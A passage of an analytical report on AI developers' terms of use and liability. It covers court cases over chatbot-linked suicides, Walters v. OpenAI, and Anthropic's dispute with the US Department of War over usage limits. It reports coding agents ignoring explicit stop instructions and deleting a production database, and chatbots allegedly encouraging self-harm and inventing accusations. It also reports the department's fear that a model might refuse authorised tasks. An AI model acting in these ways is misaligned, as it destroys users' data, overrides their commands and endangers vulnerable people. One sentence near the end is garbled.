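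The models' behaviour was partly predictable too. Invented citations were a well-known problem long before Deloitte's report. Replit might have argued in July 2025 that nobody expected an agent to disregard eleven warnings, but that argument was much weaker by April 2026. Crane lists several earlier incidents with Cursor, including one in December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands.

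An English criminal case comes closer to an unforeseen use, since few developers would have listed it in advance. A police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep and achieve the highest sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says the Court of Appeal condemned the method but dismissed the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence. The officer lost his frontline role. A broad category such as Anthropic's, which includes legal documents for someone else to sign, could still cover this use. But a review for accuracy would miss part of the problem, because the officer had asked for a statement designed to manipulate the judge.

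### Why the cases give no failure rate

These incidents show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. A lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it before filing leaves no public record, and neither does an engineer who stops an agent before it does damage. Charlotin's database deliberately excludes most uses of AI in court. It also includes a few cases in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

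The database has 1,390 cases from 2026 so far, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents people have filed with courts this year, so the rate is unknown. It would be about one in 720 if they filed a million documents and one in 72 if they filed 100,000. Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Reported cases also come mostly from settings where someone looks for mistakes and can prove them. Opposing lawyers are paid to find weaknesses in a court filing, and people notice a missing database within minutes. A rejected rental applicant doesn't see how applicants were ranked, so a careless review of the ranking is far less likely to be reported. The facts of the gravest allegations, about deaths and injuries after conversations with chatbots, are still being disputed in court.

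Incident records can also be wrong or out of date. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that includes an AI-generated summary of the PocketOS case. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" among the consequences, although Railway later recovered the data. Someone who counted incidents from such summaries would record a temporary but costly loss as permanent.

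## Disputes over whether the developer's terms bind

Several families have sued AI companies over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI has cited its terms of use in its defence. Anthropic has used its terms for a different purpose, to stop the US military from using Claude in two particular ways. Few of these disputes have reached a final judgment, so it matters whether a statement comes from a complaint, a company's reply or a court. The table shows where the disputes stood in early December 2026.

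| Dispute | What the company relied on | What courts have decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, over a teenager's suicide | Its ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm, among other defences | No known ruling on that defence |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, over an invented accusation | Its warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong | Judgment for OpenAI |
| State attorneys general against OpenAI, over claims that ChatGPT is safe | Its protections for young users | No known ruling |
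| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a teenager's suicide | In Google's case, its distance from the app | The claims could proceed, and the parties then settled |
| Anthropic against the Department of Defense | Two limits in its usage policy | Two courts disagree about the government's reaction, and neither has enforced the limits |

### Misuse as a defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed a wrongful-death suit that August, one of several that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, and that it eventually gave him information about methods and helped him with a plan. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", and Bloomberg's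 *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claim that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide.

In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it pointed out that Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI argued that if ChatGPT did contribute, the cause was his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

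OpenAI relied on its terms in denying responsibility for the suicide of a teenager, Raine. The terms ban users from asking for advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on output as their only source of truth, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. OpenAI also argued that Raine broke its rule against bypassing safeguards, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused the company of shifting the blame onto the teenager.

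The word "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with those rules. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* notes that OpenAI's policies ban suicide and self-harm by name. They also ban bypassing safeguards, so OpenAI must have considered all of these uses. OpenAI could answer that it foresaw the general danger but not this course of events. But under the rule on foreseeable misuse, a maker need not have predicted the particular accident. The word may also matter less than the press coverage suggests, because defendants commonly list every defence they might later need, and OpenAI may never argue this one at trial.

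"Misuse" is a more serious defence, since Raine probably did break the rules as written. But his breaking them does not show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT with reasonable care. Raine was using the company's own product, with no downstream developer involved, and OpenAI could have ended the conversations. If its systems flagged more than 200 messages, a jury might ask why nobody acted on them. American law also generally lets minors back out of contracts, so it is doubtful that the terms bound him.

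The clause about relying on output is in effect an oversight instruction that makes the user the reviewer. It protects against factual errors, for instance by prompting a student to look up a date. But the parents allege that the chatbot encouraged their son, and checking its facts would not have protected him from that. A suicidal 16-year-old is also very poorly placed to act as a reviewer.

No court seems to have ruled on the misuse defence. In January, the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a petition to handle Raine's case together with similar ones from San Francisco, San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), a judge granted the petition, which covered 12 wrongful-death suits, and paused the suits until the courts assigned a trial judge.

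Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges in a federal suit that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause the suit while state courts deal with the mother's death. The mother's case shows a limit of any defence based on terms. OpenAI could argue that Soelberg's misuse led to her death, but it could hardly hold her to terms that he accepted.

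### Why warnings helped OpenAI in Walters

OpenAI's warnings did help it in a defamation case that the radio host Mark Walters brought in the state of Georgia. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that after several failed attempts ChatGPT invented a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement.

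Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial, and gave three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, a test quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that OpenAI repeatedly warned users about inaccuracy, including in its terms, and that the answers contained contradictions and other red flags. Riehl also admitted he had not believed the accusation, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.

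Her other two reasons were that Walters could not prove fault and could not recover damages. The warnings were also relevant to fault. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says it showed that the company was not even negligent, because it worked hard to reduce invented answers and to warn users about those that remained.

Warnings mattered so much because defamation depends on what a reader understands. If a warning leads the only reader to disbelieve an accusation, the accusation has done little or no damage. But a wrong drug dose poisons a patient who takes it even if the screen displayed a warning about possible errors. A warning that rankings may be inaccurate also does not help a rejected tenant if the landlord reads it and follows the ranking anyway.

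OpenAI's terms did not bind Walters, who took no part in the conversation, but they were evidence of what Riehl knew when he read the answer. Riehl was also a journalist who was competent to review the answer and distrusted it. If he had believed the summary and printed it, OpenAI's case would have been harder to defend. The ruling comes from a county trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere. OpenAI had also failed to get the case dismissed at the start, so the warnings became decisive only after the parties had collected evidence about Riehl.

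### How OpenAI presented ChatGPT

A company that warns users in its terms may give a different impression in its marketing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

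These are allegations, and a court may find that OpenAI's public statements were more careful than the states claim. But the suits avoid the main difficulty in Raine, because a state never accepted the terms of use and so does not have to explain a breach of them. Relying on a warning in those terms would also make it harder for OpenAI to defend any advertisement that contradicts the warning.

### Google's distance from Character.AI

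In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a court considered whether a company further up the supply chain could be liable for another company's chatbot. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and others. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). At that stage she had to treat Garcia's factual allegations as true, and she decided only whether the claims could go ahead.

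Character Technologies argued that strict product liability could not apply because software is not a product. Conway rejected this argument, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) interprets the order as extending to a chatbot the reasoning of earlier social media cases, in which courts looked at how a design functions. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech.

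Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the Character.AI app. Its spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025). Garcia alleged that the app's founders had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while at Google. By her account, Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in 2021 to start their own company. She also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without the computing services Google later supplied.

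Conway applied the rule on component makers that protected DuPont in the Teflon case, but reached the opposite result. She held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public. Google could be one, however, if it contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development or substantially participated in integrating a model into the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind this theory.

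Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies to distribute a defective product. Garcia based the allegation of knowledge on research in which Google employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, and the allegation of help on computing services that Google had adapted to Character Technologies' needs. Conway contrasted this with an earlier Supreme Court case in which Twitter had offered everyone the same services.

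This contrast gives developers another reason not to help individual customers design their oversight. The use of internal research is more troubling, because a developer that studies how its model fails creates evidence that it knew of the danger. Sharing the findings with customers would presumably count in its favour, however.

Garcia and the companies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had supplied part of it.

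### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

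In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to include such a clause in every contract to buy AI services.

Anthropic based its case mainly on its knowledge of the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military operations. Anthropic thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user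 intended.

The department replied that the law and officials who answer to the president should set the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the more practical argument that a commander cannot plan around a critical tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

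Both sides have relevant knowledge. Anthropic knows how Claude fails in tests, while the department knows its targets, its commanders and the time they have to decide. The department's argument about authority is weaker where no law addresses a use, because "all lawful uses" then includes any use that nobody has yet prohibited. Anthropic's argument also has a weakness, because a limit based on what a model cannot do reliably needs revising whenever a better model arrives. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas raised this problem at a hearing in May, pointing out that AI in three months' time would be totally different from today's.

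Anthropic could not see whether the department kept to either limit. The California court found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after the department deployed it. A monitoring tool in the government version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them. Under the four-part test, the limits reached the department, but nobody outside it could check them. Their wording was also open to dispute, for example over how many people make surveillance "mass", or how much a human must do before a weapon stops being autonomous.

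Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic had also wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence of any other attempt to control operations. Still, the difficulty Michael raised is real, because a supplier that allows exceptions must have someone available to grant them, and a military unit under attack may not have time to call.

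### The government's reaction and two rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for goods essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Formal designations as a supply chain risk followed in early March under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained to the appeals court in Washington. Because two statutes were used, two courts have ruled on what is essentially one dispute.

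In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in March. According to the text in *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that it was not for her to decide who should set limits on military AI, and that everyone agreed the department could choose another supplier. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair procedure, and misapplied a law meant for saboteurs. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

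The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation, ruling by two votes to one on 25 September that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Katsas's majority opinion accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

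The two courts' views of the technology conflict less than their conclusions do. Lin found that Anthropic could not tamper with a model already in use, which the government no longer disputed. But Anthropic would still train that model's successor, and Katsas was thinking partly of models the department would need later. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. How reassuring this is depends on whether the tests would reveal a refusal that occurs only in rare situations.

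Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

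### OpenAI's terms for the same customer

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's national security principles, now part of its usage policy, require customers such as the Pentagon to preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force.

OpenAI's policy requires people to exercise judgement but leaves the choice of weapon to the customer. This avoids the argument over whether a given system is "autonomous". An officer who approves 50 targets an hour from a list has exercised some judgement, but the policy sets no minimum for deciding whether that is enough.

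It is also unclear what happens if the condition is stricter than the law. Hegseth's order covers all of the department's AI suppliers, so OpenAI's contract presumably permits any lawful use. If the law allowed a weapon to fire without a human decision, the department could cite that clause and OpenAI could cite its policy, and a court would have to decide which prevails. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just won a customer Anthropic was losing. But according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

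### What the terms have achieved

A developer's terms have clearly succeeded as a defence only once, in Walters, where they served as evidence of what a sceptical reader believed. That gives little reason to expect them to defeat claims over deaths, in which the person who died either trusted the chatbot or never used it. Courts could still treat a user's breach of the terms as one cause among several and reduce what OpenAI has to pay, but a trial or an appeal in the California cases would be needed to settle that.

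Anthropic's terms did little to limit a powerful customer beyond giving the company a reason to refuse a contract. Anthropic sued over its punishment for insisting on the two limits, but it did not ask a court to make the department respect them, and no court has done so. The dispute may have weakened other developers' terms, because a company that watched a competitor lose its government business has a motive to accept "all lawful uses". Letting agencies and insurers have no comparable power over Anthropic, although they can move to a developer with laxer rules.

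The people affected by a model's use have gained least from the terms themselves. Neither Walters nor Suzanne Adams was a party to them, and the Americans whom the surveillance ban was meant to protect would have no obvious way to learn of a violation. In one case, the developer's control over access helped an outsider. A woman told a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had reinforced his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and in April 2026 a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She could seek the order because she knew who was using the model and which company ran it, whereas rejected tenants seldom know whose model ranked them.
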